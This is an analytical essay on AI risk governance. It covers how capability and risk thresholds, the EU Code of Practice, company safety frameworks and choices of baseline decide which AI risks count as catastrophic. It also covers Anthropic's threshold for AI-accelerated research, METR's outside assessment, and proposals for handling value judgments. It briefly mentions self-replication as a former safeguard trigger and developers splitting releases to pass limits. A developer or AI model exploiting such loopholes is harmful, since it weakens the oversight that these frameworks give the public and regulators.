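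Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 6 billion people from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million. It would prevent 60 expected deaths. The same money could instead save either 10 or 1,000 people for certain.

| Rule | Choice if the money could save 10 people | Choice if it could save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Safety measure | Save the 1,000 |
| Cutoff at one in a million | Save the 10 | Save the 1,000 |
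| Maximin | No preference | No preference |
| Strict catastrophe-averse rule | Safety measure | Safety measure |

The cutoff gives the answer that many people would want for a single speculative disaster. But it would give the same answer for each of a thousand such disasters with separate safety measures, even though their combined probability would be about 2 in 100,000, well above the cutoff.

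Maximin ranks the options equally here because everyone could die whichever one the government chooses. It can also rule out an action over a minuscule risk. If a strangelet is the only disaster on the list, maximin forbids running RHIC even at a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, because the worst outcome of running it is the end of the world and the worst outcome of leaving it off is some lost research. If the list also includes an asteroid, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin no longer forbids running RHIC. The result depends on which disasters the assessor lists, and more accurate probabilities would not change it.

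The strict catastrophe-averse rule uses probability, but it ranks even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe above saving any number of lives from ordinary risks. The precautionary principle, which appears in many international treaties, calls for measures against a possible catastrophe even without full scientific proof of cause and effect. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines Peterson's argument that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot serve as a decision rule.

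A milder rule could multiply catastrophic deaths by a fixed weight. With a weight of 10, the safety measure would count as preventing 600 deaths, which is more than 10 but less than 1,000. This allows trade-offs, but someone has to choose the weight. Because the rule still multiplies probability by harm, a large enough speculative disaster can outweigh everything else.

Both catastrophe-averse rules also need a definition of catastrophe. If that definition were at least a million deaths, the strict rule would give a remote chance of killing a million people absolute priority over a much greater chance of killing 999,999.

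## Whether AI threshold methods already decide what counts as catastrophic

Most developers of frontier AI rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers rarely define a catastrophe by a number of deaths. A capability threshold combines a severity category, a judgment about probability and an acceptable level of risk in one sentence, and the acceptable level is usually the hardest to identify.

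### How an ability stands in for a level of risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly specify how much risk is too much. A company might declare that its model must not raise the probability of a certain kind of attack by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

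Suppose a company follows this advice for biological attacks that would kill at least 1,000 people. Its limit is an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the yearly probability of such an attack.

1. The company's analysts estimate that 1,000 people a year would attempt an attack, and that without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly probability is therefore about 1%.
2. The limit allows this to rise to 1.5%, so a model may increase each attacker's chance of success by at most half.
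3. The analysts decide which test result would indicate that much help. They might settle on beginners completing twice as many laboratory tasks with the model as with a search engine.
4. The company puts this test result in its policy as the capability threshold.

The advantage of the approach is that evaluators now only have to run the laboratory test. But if 2,000 people a year would attempt an attack, a model at the threshold would raise the yearly probability from 2% to 3%, which is twice the limit. A company that publishes only the threshold leaves out the number of attackers and the reasoning that connects laboratory tasks to attacks, so an outsider cannot work out the level of risk from it.

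AI threshold methods may often not set a level at which harm counts as catastrophic. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers typically just compare test results with capability thresholds, and estimate what a model can do rather than the risk it poses.

### The tiers in the EU Code of Practice

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), including Anderljung, ask developers to do both. Their Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, as the drafters explain in a statement reproduced in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*.

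A developer that signs the code agrees to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, and determine whether it is acceptable. The analysis has to include an estimate of "the probability and severity of harm". For the decision about acceptability, the developer defines risk tiers for each risk. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- They "are defined in terms of model capabilities", although the developer may also use the model's behavioural tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures.
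- They "are measurable".
- They include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model".

For risks that the code does not specify, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that fail. It may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

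The code gives no figure for "acceptable". The developer has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but it chooses the tiers and judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the tiers in advance at least prevents a developer from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a release. This protection is limited because the developer has until two weeks before the model goes on the market to confirm its framework, and by then it may have seen many of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records how and why.

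The code does require every tier to refer to capabilities. Suppose a chatbot has a small chance of encouraging a user's delusions, and its audience grows from 1 million people to 100 million. The expected harm grows about a hundredfold, but the model's capabilities are the same, so the chatbot stays in the same tier if tiers depend only on capabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that tiers could instead classify systems by expected harm, which would move the chatbot to a higher tier. Developers that sign the code could add such a measure but don't have to.

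Requiring tiers to be measurable also favours some risks over others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer can more easily write a tier for an ability that has a good test, even if other abilities are more dangerous.

The code also allows the risk estimate to be a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. The developer must consider this estimate when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but no rule specifies how. Two developers with the same evidence could therefore both follow the code and reach different verdicts.

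Optional wording may fill some of these gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for a framework under the code. In one version, METR offers sample language for an "unacceptable" tier for cyberattacks and notes that the code does not prescribe this language. In a later version, METR (2025) adds that the template is not necessarily its idea of an ideal framework. If several developers copied the sample language, they would share a definition of unacceptable risk that no regulator had chosen.

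### Company frameworks and a planned US standard

Companies had begun writing such frameworks before the EU code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all new or revised that year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

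Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Stelling and her co-authors argue that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders then have trouble examining it. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They focused on preselected categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a danger outside those categories might never get a threshold.

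These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their behaviour. The scorers all worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the ideal framework behind the criteria, so the scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management.

Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version matched each capability level with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

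The policy covers "catastrophic risk", a term Anthropic uses in its "plain meaning" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. One threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons, which a footnote describes as weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed California's legal threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did. A model that could help to design a new weapon of that size, but nothing worse, would not meet Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents, so it uses at least two catastrophic thresholds at once.

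A US standard may eventually make some of these choices for many companies. On 16 June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announced a project called *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The framework will cover the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems. INCITS, a committee accredited by ANSI, is running the project, which was still recruiting participants from industry, government, universities and civil society when it was announced.

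The project's scope already involves a choice, because deciding which risks are "unique" to frontier AI means comparing it with everything else. ANSI mentions distinct risks to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. AI-assisted fraud might cost more than either, but a committee could exclude it as not unique to frontier AI.

### Which baseline to measure from

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose a developer is not allowed to raise the yearly probability of a certain attack by more than 0.5 percentage points, and the probability was 1% before its first model. The developer then releases five models, each of which adds 0.3 points.

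| Release | Yearly probability of an attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.3 (passes) |
| Second | 1.6% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.6 (fails) |
| Third | 1.9% | 0.3 (passes) | 0.9 (fails) |
| Fourth | 2.2% | 0.3 (passes) | 1.2 (fails) |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 0.3 (passes) | 1.5 (fails) |

The evidence and the limit are the same in both columns, but the developer passes five times when each release is measured from its predecessor and only once when each is measured from the original baseline. A stricter limit does not make the two methods agree, because any limit low enough to stop the second release when measured from its predecessor would also stop the first, which passes against the original baseline. The developer could also get around a stricter limit by splitting each improvement into smaller releases.

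There is a good argument for measuring risk from what already exists, since refusing to release a model protects nobody if attackers can freely download an equally useful one. But this depends on whether the developer still controls the earlier risk. If it published its first four models for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, and withholding the fifth prevents only the last 0.3 points. If it runs all the models on its own servers, it could switch them off and return the probability to 1%, so it is responsible for the full 1.5 points, even though comparing the fifth model with the fourth shows an increase of only 0.3.

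Using competitors as the baseline can also let dangerous models pass. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that its own adds no risk, because attackers could use the other. Both pass even if the limit on added risk is zero, although withdrawing both models would remove the danger. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

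Some written methods already use such baselines. Under the EU code, a developer does not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief could get a better model for free. But it also means that when one company makes a powerful model available for download, other companies' security obligations shrink. The code also reduces several duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, including the duty to give outside evaluators access.

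Anthropic uses different baselines for different purposes in the same policy:

- The threshold for new biological weapons asks whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise need. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline stays fixed as models improve.
- When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it may take into account the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Its earlier policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors did.
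- When it releases a model, it has to publish an extra risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Several small improvements can therefore add up to a required analysis, even if no single one would be enough.

Anthropic argues that it should consider competitors because if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. To limit the use of this argument, it requires its reports to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision to proceed in which marginal risk plays a major part. These rules make the choice of baseline visible, but a reader who thinks a company should answer for all the risk it creates will still reach a different conclusion from the same report.

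### A threshold that applies on expectation

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If AI systems improve their successors quickly enough, all the other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically.

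For progress to count as dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" it at double the baseline rate, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would bring two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

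When a threshold applies depends heavily on whether it measures overall progress or researcher productivity. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers' work by roughly four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she calls the estimate very uncertain. If she is roughly right, a threshold of doubled researcher productivity, which Anthropic distinguishes from its own, would have applied much earlier.

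Whether AI has accelerated progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose progress continues at the old rate of ninefold a year, but would have slowed to threefold without AI. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because two threefold years make a ninefold improvement, but no faster than in the past. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not count. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize."

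Four months later the wording became important. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's successive statements. In an August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In early November, as it prepared to go public, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

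METR had been examining the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic provided data over about 11 weeks and let staff give interviews (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

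Every row of this table uses a doubling as the threshold and METR's comparison period as the baseline. With an estimate of 2 and a range from 1.3 to 3, whether the threshold is met depends on the rule for handling uncertainty.

| Rule | Verdict on METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Met if the company is confident that progress has doubled | Not met |
| Met if the best estimate is at least double | Borderline |
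| Met if the company cannot rule out a doubling | Met |

Unlike the other rules, Anthropic's also counts acceleration that has not happened yet. The practical reason for this is strong: evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research is finished, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR says redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material, and Anthropic did not announce which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

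People who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether the observed figures alone showed that the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the company's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met at that point. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, concluded from METR's published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

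A model can cross the threshold without posing an unacceptable risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and described the threshold as an early warning. Under its policy, Anthropic responds to a crossing with ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development, and reports that outsiders review. It has to stop only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor.

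The reviews also show that poor use of evidence can matter as much as the wording of a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from February, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not automate research.

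### Whether written methods settle the verdict

Critics of the separation between method and acceptable level could use these examples to make the following argument:

1. A verdict depends on the evidence, the method and the acceptable level.
2. The methods now being written down for frontier AI fix the unit, the baseline and the severity class.
3. Within the range of levels that developers would plausibly choose, those three choices decide the verdict.
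4. Therefore the people who write the methods are already deciding which risks count as catastrophic, whatever level anyone declares later.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but it assumes that the level can be identified separately from the method, and a capability threshold often mixes the two. Someone who objects to "significantly help individuals with basic technical backgrounds" may think that the test is poor, that so few people would attempt an attack that concern isn't justified, or that the company tolerates too much risk. The same wording is open to all three objections, and unless the level is stated, nobody can change the method while holding the level fixed.

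Premise 2 is true of some documents and not others, and it holds most strongly for those that companies can most easily change. Anthropic's policy defines a doubling, gives several baselines and compares the worst weapons with COVID-19. The EU code requires tiers based on capabilities and specifies some risks that every signatory must assess, but it leaves the unit and most of the baselines to developers. The draft European standard prEN 18228 likewise leaves acceptable levels to providers, and the US standard has so far settled only its subject.

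Premise 3 is a claim about numbers. In the invented example, the fifth release is 0.3 points above the previous model and 1.5 points above the original baseline. The choice of baseline therefore decides whether the release passes for any limit from 0.3 up to, but not including, 1.5. With either baseline, the release would fail a limit of 0.1 and pass a limit of 2. After twenty such releases, this range would extend almost to 6 points, so the choice matters more the longer a developer keeps releasing models.

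Too few developers state a level for anyone to check whether their levels fall in that range. The premise is therefore plausible for long series of releases, but unproven. Anthropic's research threshold gives it some support. The threshold was a doubling, and the observed acceleration was so close to it that the result could depend on the rule for counting expectations. If the threshold had been tenfold, the observed acceleration would have been far below it under any of the rules.

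A severity class leaves some harms out of the assessment, and even an acceptable level of zero does not apply to a harm that the method leaves out, as with damage to habitats under prEN 18228. For example, a developer whose policy covered only pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 could ignore a new weapon capable of killing 5,000 people. The conclusion therefore holds for harms outside the class without premise 3, and no such check is needed. The method decides the verdict on harms inside the class only when different methods give answers on both sides of the limit, as with the cancer models.

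### Freedom and manipulation

Defenders of the current approach can reply that these methods leave companies much freedom. The EU code is voluntary, and a developer that signs it can define its own tiers, choose its own safety margin and add measures of risk that the code does not require. If a baseline or severity class turns out to be unreasonable, the company that wrote it can replace it, because no outside committee has fixed the choice. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

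This is a good reply to the claim that standards bodies already control the verdicts, but it weakens the separation between method and level. A regulator who sets a limit relies on others not being free to choose the method. When one company selects the threshold, the baseline, the test and the safeguards, it can make a model pass by changing any of them, including by choosing a favourable reading of the risk. It may do so without bad intent, since a team under pressure to release a model will find arguments for release more persuasive.

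The other reply is that an unwritten method would be worse. METR was able to argue that 1.97 was close to the threshold only because Anthropic had committed itself to a factor of 2. If the company had just promised to watch for "worrying acceleration", nobody outside could have said when it arrived. Readers can also disagree with revisions because they are on record. Anthropic's changelog shows that in 2024 the company decided that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, once a trigger for stronger safeguards, would only prompt further testing. The National Research Council recommended written guidelines for cancer risk for a similar reason.

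Writing a method down exposes manipulation, but it does not make the choices in it fair, and it can create new incentives. Stelling and colleagues explain that under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Regulators can enforce a promise to use a specific baseline and numerical limit much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law makes precise commitments riskier for the companies that offer them.

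Company methods can also remain in use after the companies themselves have dropped them. GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A company can replace its baseline in the next version of its framework, as Anthropic did when it began to take competitors into account. If a legislature or standards committee has already copied the old baseline, other developers may have to keep using it until that body agrees to revise it.

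## Proposals for handling the value judgments

A legislature that copies a company's baseline into law also adopts the value judgment in it, perhaps without noticing. Philosophers, regulators and scientific advisers have proposed four ways to handle such judgments. Suppose a committee is writing a safety standard for AI and has to decide whether a $1 billion loss that injures nobody counts as catastrophic. The committee could:

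- require assessors to give a verdict for each answer, and let whoever uses the assessment choose between them
- choose an answer itself, publish its reasons and consult the people concerned
- ask a government to choose before anyone assesses a model
- bring engineers, officials and people at risk together to decide the question, along with the acceptable level of risk.

### Conditional verdicts

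The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, defends the ideal of neutral assessment. He thinks scientists can give practical advice without relying on their own values if they state it conditionally. The user of the advice supplies the goal. The scientist lists the possible ways of reaching it, with their side effects, and says which is best under a stated weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Schurz insists on listing the side effects because people may accept a goal before they realise the drawbacks of pursuing it.

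He criticises a December 2020 statement on COVID-19 by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The academy called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view, although the need for one also depended on how much people valued health compared with freedom. A year later, it described two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or limits on contact for unvaccinated people only. Anyone who preferred the second could then disagree with the academy's preference without rejecting its science.

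Schurz's main example is the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. In October 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to several years in prison for giving the all-clear after a series of tremors. The experts said they had only described the tremors as within the normal range. A court acquitted them in 2014, but not the official, who had passed the all-clear to the media.

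Schurz thinks the experts should have stated the probability and explained what it meant for people with different priorities. The calculation resembles the one for Rudner's drug and belt buckles, except that the burden of leaving home is the same whether or not there is an earthquake. Leaving is better if the probability of a strong earthquake is greater than that burden divided by the harm of being at home when it strikes. At a probability of 5%, leaving is better for people who consider the harm more than 20 times as bad as the burden.

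Schurz imagines that the tremors raise the probability from 0.5% to 1%. Leaving is worthwhile if the harm is more than a certain multiple of the cost of leaving, and that multiple then falls from 200 to 100. To use invented figures, a mother who puts the harm at 150 times the cost should now take her children away, while a farmer who has livestock to feed and puts it at 50 times can reasonably stay. Whoever issued an all-clear would have made the same choice for both of them.

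The probability may be uncertain. If it lies between 4% and 6%, people who put the harm between about 17 and 25 times the cost get no clear answer. Schurz accepts that this will sometimes happen and suggests they could use the average instead.

Under this proposal, a standard would have to list every choice that the evidence leaves open and require a verdict for each option. The strongest objection is that this would produce too many verdicts to use. The National Research Council's Red Book listed 38 such choices in two steps of a cancer assessment. With only two options for each, there would be about 275 billion combinations.

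Schurz would reduce the number by assessing risks under only a few sets of values, which match the political positions of the main groups in society. He also thinks better science can settle some choices, such as whether a carcinogen has a threshold. But better curve-fitting would not have helped the laboratory in the earlier example, because both curves fitted its data. Somebody also has to decide which groups' values to include. If every set ignored damage to habitats, for instance, people who cared about habitats would find no verdict that reflected their view.

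Each household in L'Aquila could make its own choice, but a regulator has to give one verdict for everyone on a chemical plant or an AI model. Conditional verdicts would show her how the answer depends on values, but she would still have to decide whose values to use.

### Transparency, social priorities and engagement

Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, accepts that assessors will make value judgments and asks how they can make them responsibly. He proposes three principles:

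- Transparency: scientists should be as clear as possible about their data, methods and assumptions, so that others can see how values affected the result.
- Representativeness: judgments should follow widely recognised ethical principles or, where these are unsettled, the broad priorities of society.
- Engagement: scientists, officials, companies and the public should discuss the important judgments, including those in standards.

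Elliott treats transparency, attention to society's priorities, and discussion as rules of thumb that make up for each other's weaknesses. If a study collected the wrong kind of data, disclosing this does not repair it, so scientists should consider society's priorities before they start. People disagree about those priorities, so they need to discuss them. They can't discuss every technical detail, though, and some will dislike the outcome. Transparency at least allows them to do their own analysis.

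For example, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the International Agency for Research on Cancer disagreed about whether the weedkiller glyphosate is likely to cause cancer. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, said this was not surprising, because the two agencies had considered different evidence and used different methods. Elliott agrees, and wants policymakers to treat such disagreements as reasonable instead of assuming that one side is corrupt or ignoring the facts.

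Definitions can cause similar disagreements. In the mid-1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that interferes with natural hormones. The European Union's definition also required harm to health. A chemical that altered hormone levels but had no known effect on health would meet only the American definition, and further tests of the chemical would not show which definition was better.

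Joint research can help identify the judgments behind a dispute. Many academic scientists found signs that low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, could be harmful, but most industry-funded studies done for regulators did not. US agencies and academic researchers set up a shared programme to find out why the results differed.

Under Elliott's principles, whoever writes a standard would have to explain each important choice, say which social priorities it reflects, and let the people concerned take part in the drafting. This last step is difficult. Elliott reports that guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already determine many of the judgments in chemical testing, but civil society groups can find it hard to influence them. Participants with more money and political power have an advantage.

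Disclosure also doesn't make anyone accountable. Hartley and Pearce (2014), in *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science*, describe how EFSA consults the public on its guidance for risk assessments. EFSA presents this guidance as scientific opinion and accepts only scientific comments. In a 2012 consultation on genetically modified animals, it said it would not consider submissions about policy outside its remit. Anyone could read the draft and comment on its science, but EFSA could disregard an objection that it was not cautious enough.

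Disclosure also does not always increase trust. According to research that Schurz cites, when experts reveal their values, people who share those values trust them more and others trust them less.

### Policy set in advance

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards on behalf of two United Nations agencies. Principles it adopted in 2003 require risk managers to establish a "risk assessment policy", in consultation with the experts and all other interested parties, before the experts begin an assessment. The commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments* (2007) guides national authorities.

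The Codex Alimentarius Commission defines a risk assessment policy as "documented guidelines on the choice of options and associated judgments". Hartley and Pearce list the kinds of questions it covers: which effects to consider, what counts as evidence and how much is enough, how to interpret it, how to deal with uncertainty, and how much precaution to take. A policy can be specific to a type of risk. For example, the Commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) contains a separate one for traces of veterinary drugs in food.

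After the managers set the policy, the experts carry out the assessment and report their assumptions, uncertainties and any minority opinions. The managers then determine how the uncertainty should affect the decision. The Red Book also used the term "risk assessment policy", but for choices made within the assessment. Codex assigns these choices to risk management, so that the people who set the acceptable level of risk also settle the value judgments in the method.

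A standards committee that followed Codex would have to refer value judgments to a political authority. For example, CEN and CENELEC would ask the European Commission whether damage to habitats should count as harm, and then write its answer into prEN 18228.

Governments may well make these value judgments differently. Hartley and Pearce cite research by Millstone and colleagues, who argue that differences in risk assessment policy can explain trade disputes over beef hormones, a growth hormone for dairy cows, and genetically modified maize. An international standard for AI could lead to similar disputes if it left each country to make the value judgments.

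The main weakness of this proposal is that political authorities lack technical expertise. A minister can say how cautious she wants an assessment to be but may not realise that the choice of baseline affects how cautious it is. Hartley and Pearce think that the European Commission should set the policy for food safety in the EU under the Codex rules. In practice, EFSA's experts write much of it as scientific guidance. These experts understand the choices, but voters cannot hold them to account.

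Codex tries to solve this problem by requiring managers to consult assessors and keep in contact with them. This would help the minister find the important choices, although she would still depend on her advisers to describe the options fairly. She would also have to anticipate the choices before the assessment began, which is hard when a technology changes quickly. Even Anthropic, which knows its own systems well, had to rewrite its threshold for faster AI research because the old one was difficult to apply.

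### Deciding with the people affected

In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed involving affected people throughout the assessment. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the first chapter of its report, argues that experts should not finish their analysis before anyone else discusses it.

The committee reasoned that an accurate assessment can address the wrong question. The Environmental Protection Agency spent $6 million reassessing the health risks of dioxin, focusing on how cancer risk depends on the dose. But a town deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator faces many other chemicals too, and may care as much about whether it already has more than its share of toxic sites. Studies of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada concentrated on the risk of leaks, but many opponents wanted to know why the waste should go to a state that had no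 nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site.

The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* describes a procedure from Western Europe that combines the two:

1. Interest groups list the possible decisions and the outcomes they care about. Any outcome that one group suggests goes on the list.
2. Experts estimate how each decision would affect each outcome. They record their disagreements on video.
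3. Panels of randomly chosen citizens study the evidence, question the experts and recommend a decision. Ideally, the agency has promised in advance to follow the recommendation if it can.

There is some evidence that deliberation can change decisions. In 1989 the Florida Power Corporation was choosing among 172 possible areas for a coal-fired power station. An advisory group of community leaders wanted the power station to be near land that people had already disturbed, to protect untouched areas. The company's experts had not originally listed this criterion, but it strongly influenced the choice of site. The company's staff also moved their weights for the criteria closer to the group's.

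In another case, the Environmental Protection Agency invited interested groups to negotiate rules on drinking water. Chlorine kills germs in water but reacts with organic matter to form chemicals that can cause cancer. The agency had presented the problem as a trade-off between the dangers of germs and of these chemicals. Some negotiators suggested removing the organic matter first, which would reduce the need for chlorine. After hearing from 23 experts, the negotiators proposed both limits on the harmful chemicals and measures to prevent pollution, which nobody had expected at the start.

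The National Academies' *Implementing the New Approach* reports, however, that the wider political system overturned the negotiators' conclusions. The same happened to a Californian project that ranked environmental risks. Its participants had persuaded the organisers to pay more attention to how fairly the risks were distributed, but critics called it unscientific to include certain risks to human welfare, and the governor distanced himself from the findings. Deliberation changed the analysis in all three cases but did not settle the policy in two of them.

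The committee chose these cases as illustrations and warned that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated. The cases show that deliberation can change an assessment, but not how often it does or whether the change is usually an improvement.

A later study, the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), drew partly on empirical research (Aftergood, *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, 2008). The study concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of agencies' decisions when agencies do it correctly. It also cautioned that participation done badly "has done more harm than good" (RCFP, *Research Council*, 2008). These conclusions are useful only if an agency can tell beforehand how to do it correctly, and the study sets out principles for this.

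Critics object that participation is slow and that powerful groups can capture it. The 1996 committee acknowledged that all sides in disputes over risk had demanded more analysis or discussion to delay a decision. It recommended that participants agree in advance on how to end their discussions, for instance by majority vote or by allowing any two participants to block a proposal. It also argued that leaving people out can take longer in the end, because they may challenge the decision in court.

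Capture is especially likely when the decision is about a method. People who would notice a plan for an incinerator in their town may not notice a new formula that regulators will later use to assess it. The committee warned that affected groups may not recognise the importance of such decisions or have the resources to take part, so agencies should make a special effort to include them.

Holding a long deliberation for every minor permit would be impractical. For routine decisions, the committee suggested having a broad group design the procedure once and review it periodically, and letting people appeal individual decisions. Standards authors could adopt the same approach. They would have to pay for technical help for groups that cannot afford it, discuss the method together with the acceptable level, and set dates for reopening both.

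### A survey on AI thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts on AI whom they would trust to set thresholds. They invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the others were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered the questions about who should set thresholds.

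| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, but governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The option participants liked least is close to what frontier developers do now. Participants also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

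Participants favoured broad participation, with the strongest support for input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). They may have given extra weight to expertise because they are experts themselves. Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully.

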